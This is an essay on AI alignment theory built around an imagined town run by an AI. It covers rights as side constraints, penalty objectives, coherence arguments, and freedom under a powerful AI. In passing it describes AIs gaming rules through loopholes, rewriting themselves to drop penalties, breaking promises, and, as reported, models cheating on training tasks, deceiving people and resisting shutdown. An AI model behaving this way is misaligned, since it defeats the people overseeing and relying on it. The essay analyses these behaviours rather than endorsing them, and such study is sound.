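People may agree that boundaries matter but disagree about where they are. Carlsmith asks when something becomes "someone's", whether wild animals have rights to their territory, and whether a government may tax rich paperclip-lovers to help poor people who prefer staples. Skin and skulls are comparatively clear boundaries, but most of the town's disputes would be about land, money, noise and roads. Critch's definition of boundaries by information flows may help to find the edge of an organism, but it doesn't settle who owns the mountain.

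Nearly everything people do affects someone else's space, as the smoker's smoke does. A new block of flats takes sunlight from the house behind it. If every such effect violated a right, nobody could light a stove. Nozick's weaker kind of right avoids this problem by letting the builder go ahead and compensate the neighbour. The council could keep the stronger kind for bodies and minds and use the weaker kind for smoke and shade, although someone would still have to set the amount of compensation.

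Consent settles some of the other cases. A commenter on the compilation points out that surgeons cut into people, and its compiler replies that there is no conflict if the patient agreed. But a patient who arrives unconscious can't agree, so the surgeon has to guess what the patient would have said.

Children are an even harder case, because parents routinely cross their boundaries by telling them what to eat, sending them to school and having them vaccinated. Abuse crosses the same boundaries, but differs from vaccination in the harm it does. To tell them apart, an AI would have to judge what is good for people, which a theory of boundaries was supposed to avoid. Carlsmith thinks that parents clearly may not abuse their children, even in their own living room, but that other limits on parents' control are contested.

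An AI that must not cross a boundary can also look for a permitted way to get the same result. With the sellers' consent, it could buy every shop that sells tobacco and close them all, or buy the land at the foot of the mountain and fence it off. The same commenter imagines an AI that automates the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run it themselves, and then stops. Everyone would starve, though the AI had crossed nobody's boundaries. The compiler answers that stopping would be a kind of theft if the AI had promised to carry on, but a careful AI would avoid making that promise.

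Humans can use these routes too, and towns have laws against buying up a whole market. But a capable AI would search for routes the council hadn't thought to close. A rule against crossing fences limits what the AI does to people directly, but the climbers' room to pursue their own goals also depends on what the AI owns.

### Which agents count

A system of boundaries needs a rule about who has one. Carlsmith thinks the reasons for including all of humanity in decisions about the future, such as fairness and not acting like a jerk, also apply to at least some AIs with different values. If the AIs already live alongside people and their welfare matters morally, excluding them just because they aren't human would be prejudice. Excluding them because their values differ would rest on reasoning that would also justify excluding many humans. He is even open to protecting AIs that aren't conscious,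 partly because he doubts that people's present idea of consciousness is clear enough to decide who gets protection. He tentatively suggests considering how sophisticated an agent's thinking is and whether it would have been a good partner for cooperation.

A generous rule is easy to abuse because software is easy to copy. Suppose the town has a million units of resources and 100 residents, and guarantees one unit to every mind that qualifies. The guarantee uses 100 units. If a resident then runs 999,900 copies of the simplest program that qualifies, the copies are entitled to all the remaining units.

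The council would be safer if it promised minds only freedom from interference, and not resources. Even so, if switching a program off counts as killing it, somebody has to pay for its electricity indefinitely. One answer is to make people responsible for the minds they create, as parents are for children, so whoever ran the copies would have to support them out of their own share. That removes most of the incentive to make copies, but it doesn't help if the AI is making them and already owns most of the town.

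Digital minds also make privacy harder to protect. Carlsmith holds that people have no more right to torture a digital mind on a home computer than to torture a child in a back room. To enforce this, the town's AI might have to inspect every computer, including the smoker's.

### Acting when a violation is only possible

Rules such as "never kill" are clearest when the AI knows what its acts will do. If the AI sends an ambulance across town, there is a tiny chance that it will run someone over, so a rule against any chance of killing would forbid sending it. But a rule that forbids only acts that are certain to kill would allow almost anything.

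The obvious compromise is to forbid acts that are likely enough to violate a right. If the AI may take any risk below 1%, however, it may take a hundred separate risks of 0.5%, and the chance that at least one ends in a violation is

$$1 - 0.995^{100} \approx 39\%$$

If the AI treats the hundred acts as one plan, the rule forbids the plan, even though it permits each act on its own. Whether the AI concludes that it may go ahead therefore depends on how it divides up its actions.

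Anthropic faced this problem in its 2026 constitution for Claude, which has a short list of hard constraints, including never helping with a biological weapons attack. The constraints apply when Claude knows, or thinks it quite likely, that it would be doing something forbidden. In less certain cases, Claude should use its judgement to weigh everything at stake. Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, says in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026) that he helped write the constitution.

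The hard constraints are side constraints in Nozick's sense. They limit what Claude does without giving it goals to promote, so it must never assist a biological attack but is not required to prevent one. Claude should also not undermine appropriate human oversight, even to stop somebody else's attack. Anthropic accepts this unattractive result and expects the rules to make Claude more predictable in return. Since each rule only forbids something, Claude can always obey them all by refusing to act.

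That guarantee is less useful when an AI already runs the water supply, because refusing to act could leave people without water. The constraints also cover only flagrant and extreme cases, so the smoker and the climbers would depend on the parts of the constitution that Claude weighs against other considerations.

### Turning the rules back into an objective

Carlsmith's concession suggests that the council might not have to choose between rules and an objective. A history-based objective can include a penalty for breaking a rule:

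$$U = u - Mn$$

Here $u$ is the town's health score, $n$ is the number of times the AI violates someone's rights, and $M$ is the penalty for each violation. If $u$ ranges from 0 to 100 and $M$ is 1,000, no certain violation is worthwhile. The cap on $u$ is essential, as it was in Nayebi's ranking of safety aims.

The penalty still lets the AI trade a risk of violating someone's rights for a higher score. It would accept almost a 10% chance of a violation to raise the score from 0 to 100. The council could raise $M$ to a million, but the AI would then reject a plan that gained a whole point of health if the risk of a violation was more than one in a million. With an infinite penalty, it would consider only the risk.

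It also matters whose violations the AI counts and when those violations happen. The table compares two cases. In one, a faulty update will make the AI break into two houses tomorrow unless it breaks into an engineer's house today to stop the update. In the other, the AI could break into one house to stop burglars from breaking into three.

| What the AI tries to do | Breaks into one house to stop burglars entering three | Breaks into one house today to avoid entering two tomorrow |
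|---|---|---|
| Minimise everyone's violations | Yes | Yes |
| Minimise its own violations over time | No | Yes |
| Avoid a violation in whatever it does now | No | No |

Only the last row is a full side constraint. The formula above belongs in the middle row, because $n$ adds up the AI's violations over the whole history. To reproduce the last row, the objective would have to make each violation count for more than all later ones combined. That is possible for an AI with a set end date, but in an open-ended run the penalties would have to shrink towards zero, and eventually a small gain in health would outweigh them.

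The council could instead give the AI a new objective each day that penalises only that day's violations. But then the AI has no reason today to make sure it obeys the rules tomorrow. It could rewrite itself overnight to remove the penalty, or build a helper that never had one, just as the AI described by Soares and colleagues could build machines that ignored the shutdown button. The council would need another rule against weakening the rules, with a definition of "weakening" that covers every change the AI might make to itself.

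If the council writes the rules as an objective, it therefore still has to do all the work of drawing boundaries. An AI that maximises $U$ also has a dangerous incentive to search for acts that raise its score but fall just outside the definition of a violation. An AI that cared about the residents' rights alongside its other goals, in the way Byrnes thinks people care about norms, might not search for such acts.

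## Whether a capable AI must maximise a fixed objective

Caring about the residents' rights in this way would help only if the AI kept doing so as it became more capable. Some people doubt that it would, because they expect any capable agent to end up maximising one fixed objective. The AI would then either lose its concern for rights or have to include it as a term in that objective, with all the problems of defining and weighting it. If the sceptics are wrong, the argument that a maximiser would override people may not apply to the town's AI.

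### The cost of inconsistent choices

Someone whose preferences run in a circle can lose money and get nothing for it, through a series of trades that philosophers call a money pump. In Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky imagines a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner has a mushroom slice and will pay a cent to swap a slice for one they prefer. They pay one cent for pineapple, another for onion and a third for mushroom, which leaves them with the slice they started with and three cents less. After a thousand rounds they have lost $30.

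Quantities can go wrong in a similar way. Yudkowsky's other example is a trader called Alice, who likes both apples and oranges.

| | Apples | Oranges |
|---|---|---|
| Alice starts with | 8 | 1 |
| She gives 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 |
| She gives 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 |
| She gives 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 | 1 |

Alice gave four apples for each orange and then traded oranges away for two or three apples each, so she has lost three apples. She would have done better not to trade at all, whatever she thinks an orange is worth. Yudkowsky concludes that an agent which wastes nothing it values must behave as if it measures all its values on one scale. The town's AI might care about health, clean water and consent, but if this argument is right, it would still trade one for another at some rate.

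John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences among options, which may be gambles, fit the expected utility formula exactly when they satisfy four axioms.

| Axiom | What it requires, roughly | An AI that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent | It has no ranking of clean water against consent, and isn't indifferent either |
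| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | It has preferences like the diner's |
| Independence | Adding the same chance of a third outcome to both options doesn't change which is better | It prefers leaflets to a ban, but prefers the ban if a storm might cancel either |
| Continuity | A small enough risk of the worst option is worth taking for the best | It refuses any risk of violating a right, however small, for any gain in health |

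Supporters of the argument combine this theorem with money pumps. They reason that a capable agent would notice it was losing things it valued and correct its preferences until they fitted the axioms. Yudkowsky admits that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation, but he thinks people might not be able to see the inconsistencies that remained in a powerful AI.

Training may also favour maximisers. Developers keep the versions that score best, and a model that pursues a high score by any available means may beat one that restricts how it gets there. An AI with a goal also has a reason to keep it, because it judges any replacement by its current goal, as Häggström's paperclip maximiser did. If all this is right, the council will get a maximiser whatever it intends to build.

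### Any behaviour maximises something

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, shows that the theorem alone supports much less than this. Take any AI, and let $h$ be everything that has happened so far and $a$ its next action. Then define

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if this AI would do } a \text{ after } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Any AI can be described as perfectly maximising some history-based objective, because such an objective can give the highest score to whatever the AI does at each step. This is true of an AI that prints one leaflet a day and ignores everything else, and of one that locks up every climber. So we can't tell whether an AI will leave anyone alone just from knowing that it maximises expected utility.

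Trading pizzas in a circle can even be sensible. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes describes an unpleasant customer who doesn't care about pizza but loves making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen. This customer makes the same trades as the diner and gets entertainment for a cent a trip. The money pump looked like a mistake only because Yudkowsky assumed the diner cared about which slice they ended up with.

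Coherence arguments regain some force if an agent cares only about how things end up. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* proves a result for such agents, but notes that it depends on giving no reward before the final state, because any policy is optimal for some choice of earlier rewards. An AI that wanted only for a town to have the healthiest possible population in forty years would not value moving a clinic back and forth for its own sake, so wasting money on builders to do it would be a failure by the AI's own standard. But the argument was supposed to show that the town would get roughly this kind of AI, and here it assumes so.

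Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagrees with Shah and holds that coherence arguments still give some reason to expect goals. An AI that wanted healthy residents, but also moved clinics around out of habit, would have a reason to drop the habit. This is plausible for habits that interfere with something the AI already wants. But the council can't use the argument to predict what the AI will want, and as AI Impacts points out, coherence doesn't logically require goal-directed behaviour at all. To predict whether the AI will close the mountain track, somebody has to find out which objectives training is likely to produce, and once they know that, the coherence arguments may add little.

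### Preferences with gaps

Thornley objects to an earlier step. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he argues that none of the results AI safety researchers usually cite proves that an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk losing things for nothing. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows only which preferences can be represented as maximising expected utility. The complete class theorem does deal with self-defeating strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. The link between the axioms of expected utility and avoiding losses has to come from money-pump arguments, which rest on assumptions about how agents behave.

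Thornley thinks completeness is the axiom that capable agents could most easily violate, and the agent that chose at random between pistachio and either kind of mint violates it. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may also violate it, because they may have no preference between the two and still have none if a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, to distinguish it from indifference, where any small improvement to one option would make the agent prefer it.

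Gaps can also expose an agent to a money pump. Suppose an agent has the egg and a dollar. It swaps them for the album, then swaps the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but together they leave it a dollar worse off. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid this by never choosing anything it likes less than something it has already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. If the agent knows in advance which trades are coming, can predict its own later choices and has transitive strict preferences, this policy protects it from every such pump without requiring it to act against a preference.

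The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for the axioms of expected utility theory in 2022. Thornley points out that the arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they don't work on an agent with incomplete preferences.

The policy has a drawback, since earlier choices restrict later ones. For the rest of that series of trades, the agent treats the album as better than the egg, although it has no such preference. After a long history of choices, an AI with gaps might therefore behave much like one with a full ranking. A gap also wouldn't protect the smoker's choice. If the AI has no preference between letting the smoker decide and giving the smoker ten more years, it has no reason to insist on taking the tobacco away, but no reason to leave it either. Thornley's shutdown proposal uses gaps only in preferences about when the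 AI shuts down, so it wouldn't help the smoker.

Continuity is hard to defend with money pumps for a different reason. An AI that put rights above any amount of health would pay a dollar to remove a 10% risk of violating a right, and also to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. That may be poor value, but unlike the diner, the AI doesn't suffer a certain loss.

Training also probably would not remove every inconsistency that somebody could exploit in theory. Suppose the town has three councillors who vote on what to build.

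| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Clinic | Road | School |
| Bob | Road | School | Clinic |
| Cora | School | Clinic | Road |

A majority prefers the clinic to the road, the road to the school, and the school to the clinic, so the council has the same problem as the diner. Councils and company boards still often vote like this, and many of them do well. To exploit the circle, an outsider would need to know about it and be able to offer the right trades, and fraud or threats would usually be easier. An AI would also have to use computing power to make its preferences consistent, leaving less for other tasks. So training may well remove only the most harmful inconsistencies, which would make the AI more like a maximiser without making it one.

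### Planning without one final goal

An agent can be very good at achieving goals without having one fixed goal that overrides all the others, as the LessWrong post *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?* argues. Suppose a town council asks its AI to shorten hospital waiting times on Monday and to repair the reservoir on Tuesday. Both jobs require long plans, good predictions and the ability to recover when something goes wrong, but neither requires the AI to have a goal for what the town should be like in forty years.

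*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (Dennis, 2020) notes that in AI planning research, a goal is usually a condition that a system either achieves or doesn't, so the goal can be "enough paper clips" rather than as many as possible. Such systems don't need a final goal, but researchers haven't widely agreed on how they should add new goals to the ones they choose from.

An agent with changing goals might try to stop them from changing. If on Monday the AI cares only about waiting times, and can foresee that on Tuesday it will care only about the reservoir, it could serve Monday's goal best by hiding the reservoir budget or rewriting itself overnight. A fixed goal can emerge this way, but only if Monday's goal is open-ended. If the job is to shorten waiting times this week on a set budget, the AI has little to gain from interfering with Tuesday's goal.

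Goals that depend on the situation don't guarantee anyone's freedom. The same AI might help climbers up the mountain when it works as a guide and keep them off it when it works for the rescue service. The usual arguments from instrumental convergence wouldn't reliably predict what it would do, and people couldn't assume that because it behaved well as a guide, it would behave well in another role.

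### Caring about outcomes and norms

Byrnes accepts that powerful AIs will have some preferences about the future, because an agent has to want ambitious things to happen in order to bring them about, but he thinks they can have other preferences as well. *Consequentialism & corrigibility* sketches an AI that rates each plan on whether it will lead to lots of paperclips and on whether humans will remain in control throughout, then picks a plan that does well on both. The AI would reject a plan to remove its own concern for human control, because that plan would get a terrible rating for human control. Byrnes says two hard problems remain open: how the AI would learn the concept of human control, and what it would do in situations where the concept breaks down.

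This AI still chooses the plan with the best combined rating, so by both Shah's argument and ordinary usage it maximises a history-based objective. If it combines the ratings with a weighted average, enough paperclips could outweigh human control, just as a longer life could outweigh the council's deduction of 7.5 years. Byrnes and the people he disagrees with are arguing mainly about what capable agents will want, rather than whether the formula for expected utility fits them.

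Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, considers the worry that if an AI reflected on its own motives, its concern for outcomes would override its concern for norms. He thinks the worry often comes from picturing norms as rules that the AI follows grudgingly while looking for loopholes. Someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend uses all their intelligence to be one, instead of looking for loopholes.

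A commenter on the essay replied that such preferences may not survive when an AI builds a successor. An AI that wants more people to be alive will build a successor that wants this too, but one that is only averse to committing murder itself needn't pass the aversion on, just as someone who hates picking up insects may be happy to let somebody else do it. Byrnes answered that a wish for people to keep control continuously is about the world rather than the AI's own acts, so it would apply to successors. He was less sure about ideals such as being a good friend, although a person who built a robot to murder a friend would presumably not be a good friend.

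This exchange raises a problem for Nozick's kind of rights. A side constraint is a rule about the agent's own acts, and the commenter expects an AI's successors to lose such rules. A goal of keeping people's rights intact would carry over to successors more easily, but an AI with that goal might violate one person's rights to protect several others'.

Byrnes is much more pessimistic about what developers will build. He expects future AIs to learn mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and a reward signal strengthens whatever worked. He thinks the usual rewards would produce an AI that treats people with callous indifference. Compassion and respect for norms, he thinks, come from a different kind of reward in the human brain, and nobody yet knows how to write that kind for a machine. So he believes a capable AI could have mixed preferences, but doesn't expect one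 to get them by default.

Carlsmith also wants safety to depend more on what an AI is willing to do than on the future it wants. He accepts that slightly wrong long-term values would lead to a roughly worthless world if something optimised them hard enough. A refusal to seize power leaves more room for error, since it has to hold only in the situations the AI encounters. Many image classifiers are reliable enough to use even though they make mistakes no human would make. However, an AI with some long-term aims might look for the nearest plan that its scruples allowed. Carlsmith thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on the scruples of AIs that are smarter than humans and may have quite alien motives.

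### Changing the objective

A capable AI that starts with a fixed objective might also give it up later. Totschnig (2020) argues in *Fully Autonomous AI* that a general AI may well modify its final goal as it comes to understand the world better. It would then be autonomous in the sense philosophers usually mean, able to decide its own principle of action, and not just in the engineer's sense of working without human guidance. Most writers on AI risk deny that an AI could rationally change its final goal, on the grounds that changing a goal is a bad way to achieve it. Totschnig thinks they rely on a questionable idea of what goals are.

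Even a simple goal needs interpretation. Totschnig doubts that a superintelligent machine would be stuck with one rigid definition of a paperclip, and "health" is far vaguer. The town's AI might come to think that health includes running one's own life and give the tobacco back, or it might decide that health is a matter of blood pressure and keep it.

In a published reply, Dennis agrees that AIs may change their goals, but gives more ordinary reasons why they might. No agent has a perfect model of the world, so an AI could do something that unexpectedly changes its objective. An AI that has to save time or avoid risk also may not always choose the act with the highest expected utility. Dennis doesn't accept that a fixed objective rules out autonomy. An AI whose permanent aim was to serve humanity could take up making paperclips and stop once there were enough, and most people would probably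 call that autonomous.

Dennis also points out that if the council's AI worked out for itself the values that guided its revisions, nobody could shape those values with certainty. An AI that stops pursuing health may adopt a goal that leaves the residents even less room to pursue their own.

Miller and colleagues describe a case in which a maximiser would deliberately change its objective. Suppose the AI wants to run the waterworks and promises to keep the mountain track open in return. The invented figures here show its score on its original objective.

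| What happens | Score |
|---|---|
| The council refuses | 2 |
| The council agrees and the AI keeps its promise | 7 |
| The council agrees and the AI breaks its promise | 10 |

The AI would break its promise once it had the waterworks. The council expects this and refuses, so the AI gets 2 points. But suppose the AI first changes its objective to include a 5-point penalty for breaking its word, and the council can verify the change. Breaking the promise is now worth 5 points and keeping it is worth 7, so the council can safely agree. The AI gains 5 points from the change, as measured by its old objective.

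Miller and colleagues think an AI would usually change its own objective only if it expected this to serve its old objective better, cared how others would treat it, and had an objective they could at least partly observe. An AI far more powerful than everyone else wouldn't need anybody's trust, so it would have no such reason to change, but a change it had made earlier could still last. In the paper's opening story, a paperclip maximiser gives weight to human flourishing while it is weak, and no longer wants to turn people into paperclips when it becomes strong enough to do so. It worries that its former self may have planted something to switch the old goal back on, and the council would have the same worry. If many AIs were competing fiercely, each might trade away nearly all of its original goal for one that helped it survive, and the new goal might have no place for the residents.

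### What current models show

These arguments don't establish what kind of agent training produces, so experiments are needed to find out. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) independently sampled language models' preferences and checked whether they were consistent with one another. The preferences were highly coherent, and this coherence emerged as models got larger. The models also had some unwelcome values, such as valuing themselves above humans in some cases.

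Such a pattern is unlikely to arise by chance. If a model compares three options in pairs, there are eight possible sets of answers, and two of them are circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model that answered at random would therefore contradict itself on about a quarter of all sets of three options. The result is evidence against the view that more capable models will have no stable preferences. It is weaker evidence against Thornley's view, because a model that must pick one of two options will give an answer whether it is indifferent between them or has a preferential gap. To tell the difference, a tester would have to improve one option slightly and see whether that settled the choice.

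A model may also give consistent answers without acting on them. If a model traded health against freedom at the same rate when it answered questions, ran a clinic and planned a road, that would support the view that capable AIs acquire one objective. Consistent answers from a model whose behaviour followed the norms of each job would instead support Byrnes and the critics of a single final goal.

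Much of language models' consistency may come from the people whose text they learned from. Byrnes argues that models get most of their abilities by imitating human text, and that later training only favours some of those patterns over others. He illustrates this with what he admits are rough guesses about a hard mathematical proof. A model might have a one in $10^{50}$ chance of producing the proof before any training, 0.1% after learning from text, 1% after training on people's judgements and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On these figures, imitation multiplies the chance of success far more than later training does. Byrnes expects models to become more ruthless as more of their abilities come from reinforcement learning, so good behaviour in today's models would be weak evidence about how their successors will behave.

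Byrnes bases this partly on reports from heavy users that the reasoning models available by mid-2025 lied and cheated much more than the previous generation. Some early training tasks had bugs that let models succeed by cheating, and models exploited them. Carlsmith, writing shortly before he joined Anthropic, thought that models which deceived people or resisted shutdown mostly did so for recognisable aims, such as being helpful or finishing the task, though some might have sought power or survival for its own sake. He had not yet seen an especially worrying case of a model going rogue for a strange long-term goal, but warned that this could change fast.

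Cheating for reward matters to the selection argument because a model could carry the aim of getting reward from one task to the next, and that aim could become the unchanging final goal that critics say an AI doesn't need. But a tendency to cheat on tests is far from a plan to control everything that affects the reward. The case for a single objective would be stronger if models increasingly gave up the other things they had learned to value as reinforcement learning continued, and weaker if safety training reliably stopped this, including in unfamiliar tasks.

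Training on a wide variety of tasks might make a model more likely to adopt seeking reward as a general aim. A habit that helps only in hospitals is reinforced only there, while seeking reward could be reinforced in every task. Developers need this variety to make a model generally useful, so the possibility should worry anyone who hopes that general training will produce separate, local goals. However, keeping promises or respecting a refusal could spread in the same way if it earned reward in every kind of task.

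Another test is whether a model's mistakes are systematic. Suppose the right amount to spend on a clinic is $50,000. One AI answers $70,000 every time, while another answers $30,000 half the time and $70,000 the other half. Both are always wrong by $20,000, but the first AI's error is systematic and the second's averages out to zero. We would expect systematic errors from an agent pursuing a different goal from the one its designers asked for, although a simple false belief could cause them too. If the errors of larger models became more systematic, especially on long tasks, that would support the view that capability turns an AI into a maximiser. If they stayed scattered, there would be less reason to fear an AI carrying out a harmful long-term plan, and more reason to fear one making harmful mistakes that nobody could predict or explain.

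## Whether being left alone by a superior AI is freedom

Suppose the town's AI could take away the tobacco, close the mountain track and talk anyone out of anything, but does none of these things, and the residents get what they choose. They might still be less free than they look. The AI may have foreseen each choice and planned around it so well that the choice makes no difference. And the residents can choose only as long as the AI lets them.

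### Who earned the million

The AI in Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* plans in this way. It predicts that a person will earn $999,750 and gives them $250 to bring the total to a million. Whether the person's work made any difference depends on what would have happened if they had stayed in bed. On one view, the gift was fixed at $250, so they would have had only that. On the other, the AI would have foreseen that they wouldn't work and given them the whole million.

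The table compares these two views of the top-up with Yudkowsky's other AI, which gives a flat million no matter how much the person is going to earn.

| | Person works | Person doesn't work | Difference made by working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-up, if the gift stays at $250 | $1,000,000 | $250 | $999,750 |
| Top-up, if the gift follows the forecast | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Flat million | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 |

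A similar disagreement arises in Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor offers someone two boxes. One holds $1,000, and the other holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the person to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Some people treat the prediction as fixed and take both boxes, since the money is either there already or it isn't, while others treat their decision as determining what the predictor foresaw and take only one. Yudkowsky attributes the second view of the $250 to someone who takes one box, and he agrees with it.

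Even on that view, the top-up cancels only the effect people's choices have on the outcome the AI is aiming at. A commenter on the essay points out that the worker still has a career along with a small top-up, while the idler gets a large one and a life of idleness. Suppose the town's AI gave each smoker exactly enough medicine to make up for every cigarette. The smokers would no longer control how long they lived, but most of them would probably be delighted. Yudkowsky likewise says he wouldn't mind whether he or an AI cured cancer, so long as somebody did. Losing the connection between choices and results matters when people want to bring about a result themselves, like a climber who wants to reach the summit.

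Yudkowsky raises an objection to his own view. An AI might give the flat million because it has calculated that the person will then have exactly $1,999,750, the sum it wants them to have. The gift and the final balance are the same as before, but the person has lost control again, because the AI would have given more if it had expected them to earn less. So whether the person controlled their own life seems to depend on how the AI reasoned as well as on what it did. Yudkowsky accepts this. He argues that people can care about how they reach an outcome as well as the outcome itself, and that an AI that wasn't aiming at a million would be unlikely to have picked $250.

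Another commenter suggests a simpler test, which is to ask what the AI would have done if the person had worked more or less hard. This would be easier to check than the AI's reasoning. The council could describe invented residents to the AI, some diligent and some lazy, and see whether it helps more when they work less. The test would work only if the AI treated invented residents like real ones.

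### A world with better rules

Yudkowsky bases his proposed answer on the law, where courts often follow earlier decisions even when the judges now know better, because people need to know how courts will rule before they can plan. A powerful AI could similarly give people a world with better rules and then stop meddling. The rules would have to be stable and simple enough to understand. He notes that people learn how gravity works and build aeroplanes that fly, rather than praying to gravity to spare their aeroplanes, because they know that gravity has no exceptions.

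The town's AI could develop a drug that repairs lungs, sell it at a fixed price, and ignore who buys it. A smoker who knew the terms could decide how much to smoke and how much to save for the drug. One commenter compares this with unemployment benefit, and would much rather have a fixed weekly sum than an official who decides whether more money would make the claimant lazy. Heitzig and Potham's robot similarly commits itself in advance so that people can plan.

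Good rules might be too complicated for anyone to follow. A commenter worries that people would then be living under an alien mind, though a fairly friendly one. One reply is that people need to understand only the rules, not the process that produced them. Another proposal in the comments is that one person should be able to read the entire law in a month while sleeping eight hours a night.

Even when the rules are readable, an AI that can predict how every resident will respond to each possible rulebook can pick the one that leads to the result it wants, publish it and leave. It has still chosen the result, just earlier. The residents could truthfully say that nobody interfered with them afterwards, but so could the person with the $250.

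General rules at least make this kind of steering cruder. Suppose the rulebook has ten yes-or-no rules, and each of the town's 100 residents makes ten yes-or-no choices. These choices can combine in $2^{1000}$ ways, or about $10^{301}$. But there are only $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible rulebooks, so even an AI with perfect foresight can select from at most 1,024 of those combinations. If it could write a private rule for each choice, it might be able to reach nearly all of them. A single resident's behaviour would also rarely change which rulebook was best for the whole town, so the AI wouldn't adjust the rules to cancel out that person's efforts.

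This limits how much the AI can steer, but it doesn't protect any particular choice. For example, one rule may be enough to stop most people in the town from smoking.

### Effects the AI may not aim at

The AI could also foresee the residents' choices but have no reason to influence them. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a way to build this into an objective. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what would be good for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. People's political beliefs may be an example. Their method removes the AI's incentive to control those beliefs, so its designers don't have to specify which beliefs people should have.

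They do this by having the AI score each action as if the delicate part of the world would develop just as it would have if the AI had taken some default action instead. The AI maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[U(a, Z_{\bar a})\big] \quad \text{rather than} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[U(a, Z_a)\big]$$

where $a$ is the action it is considering, $\bar a$ is the default action, and $Z_a$ is what the delicate part would become if the AI did $a$. The objective is "path-specific" because it counts only the effects that reach the score by permitted paths.

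In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with the path-specific objective assumes, when it compares plans, that the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so it sees no gain in pushing them and takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way and has no reason to rescue them. The objective removes the agent's motive to push the person but doesn't forbid it, as a side constraint would.

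The town's AI could choose its rules in the same way, treating the smoker's decision as delicate. In an example with invented figures, quitting is again worth 40 healthy years and smoking 30, and air filters add one year either way.

| Rule | Chance that the smoker quits | Expected healthy years | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 20% | 32 | 32 |
| Air filters in every pub | 20% | 33 | **33** |
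| Tobacco on sale only at dawn | 60% | **36** | 32 |

An ordinary maximiser would restrict sales to dawn. The path-specific AI may know that this would make the smoker quit, but it can't count that as a benefit, so it chooses the filters. This largely answers the worry about rules, because the AI foresees what the smoker will do under each rule but doesn't choose the rule for that reason.

But an AI that treats a person's earnings as delicate would still hand over the $250, because it takes the forecast of $999,750 as given and adds what is missing. The gift doesn't work by changing how much the person earns, so the path-specific objective allows it. The method stops an AI from using people's choices as a means, but still lets it cancel the consequences of those choices. To prevent that too, the AI would have to set the terms of its help without looking at each person's forecast, as it would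 under stable rules.

The restriction also makes the AI ignore side effects on whatever it mustn't aim at. If cleaner air made the pubs so pleasant that the smoker's chance of quitting fell to 5%, the expected healthy years would be 31.5, which is worse than with no new rule, but the AI would still score the filters at 33. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say the method is safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a part to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right places but survives any amount of fumbling.

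They tested the method on a simulated system that recommends articles to ten types of user, and assumed that users become more interested in whatever they see. The path-specific versions changed users' preferences more slowly than an ordinary version, with about the same accuracy. But the preferences still drifted, and did so somewhat even when the recommendations were random. An AI that talked to the residents every day would probably change their preferences too, even if that wasn't its goal.

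The council would also have to choose the default action and supply a model of what causes what, which experiments alone usually can't settle. And it would have to decide which parts of people's lives are delicate. These shouldn't include everything people think, since a school with no incentive to influence its pupils' thinking would be a poor one. *Free to Optimize* offers no help with this decision, and *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) treats which changes in people's preferences are legitimate as a separate problem.

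### The kind master

An AI that never steered anyone might still dominate them, as a well-meaning master dominates his slaves. Pettit thinks domination is enough to make people unfree. On his account, one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in certain choices the other is in a position to make.

*Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) counts removing an option, attaching a penalty to it or misrepresenting it as interference, so an AI that manipulated the smoker would be interfering as much as one that took the tobacco. "Arbitrary" means that nothing checks the agent's will, whether or not the agent is wicked or unreasonable. An earlier wording, quoted in *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025), is that the agent can interfere "with impunity and at will". The choices that matter most are the basic liberties, such as running one's own affairs, speaking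 and moving house, which everyone in a society can exercise at the same time.

Power can affect people even if nobody uses it. Hamilton observes that a slave will tend to do what the master wants for fear of what would happen otherwise. Hamilton also finds milder cases in existing technology, such as a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that advertisements won't reveal the surprise. Pettit thinks that people in another person's power are less than fully free even without such fear, for example if they learn about it only years later.

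The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects that this makes freedom depend on mere possibilities. Any group of people might band together against someone, so everybody would be dominated all the time. Pettit replies by distinguishing a power that an agent has now from a power that some agent might one day acquire. If the town's AI controls the gate on the mountain track, it dominates the climbers today, even if it is certain to leave the gate open. If the council would have to give it the key first, it doesn't dominate them yet, and how much they should worry depends on how likely the council is to do that. Training an AI to be kind makes it less likely to interfere but doesn't remove its power to do so.

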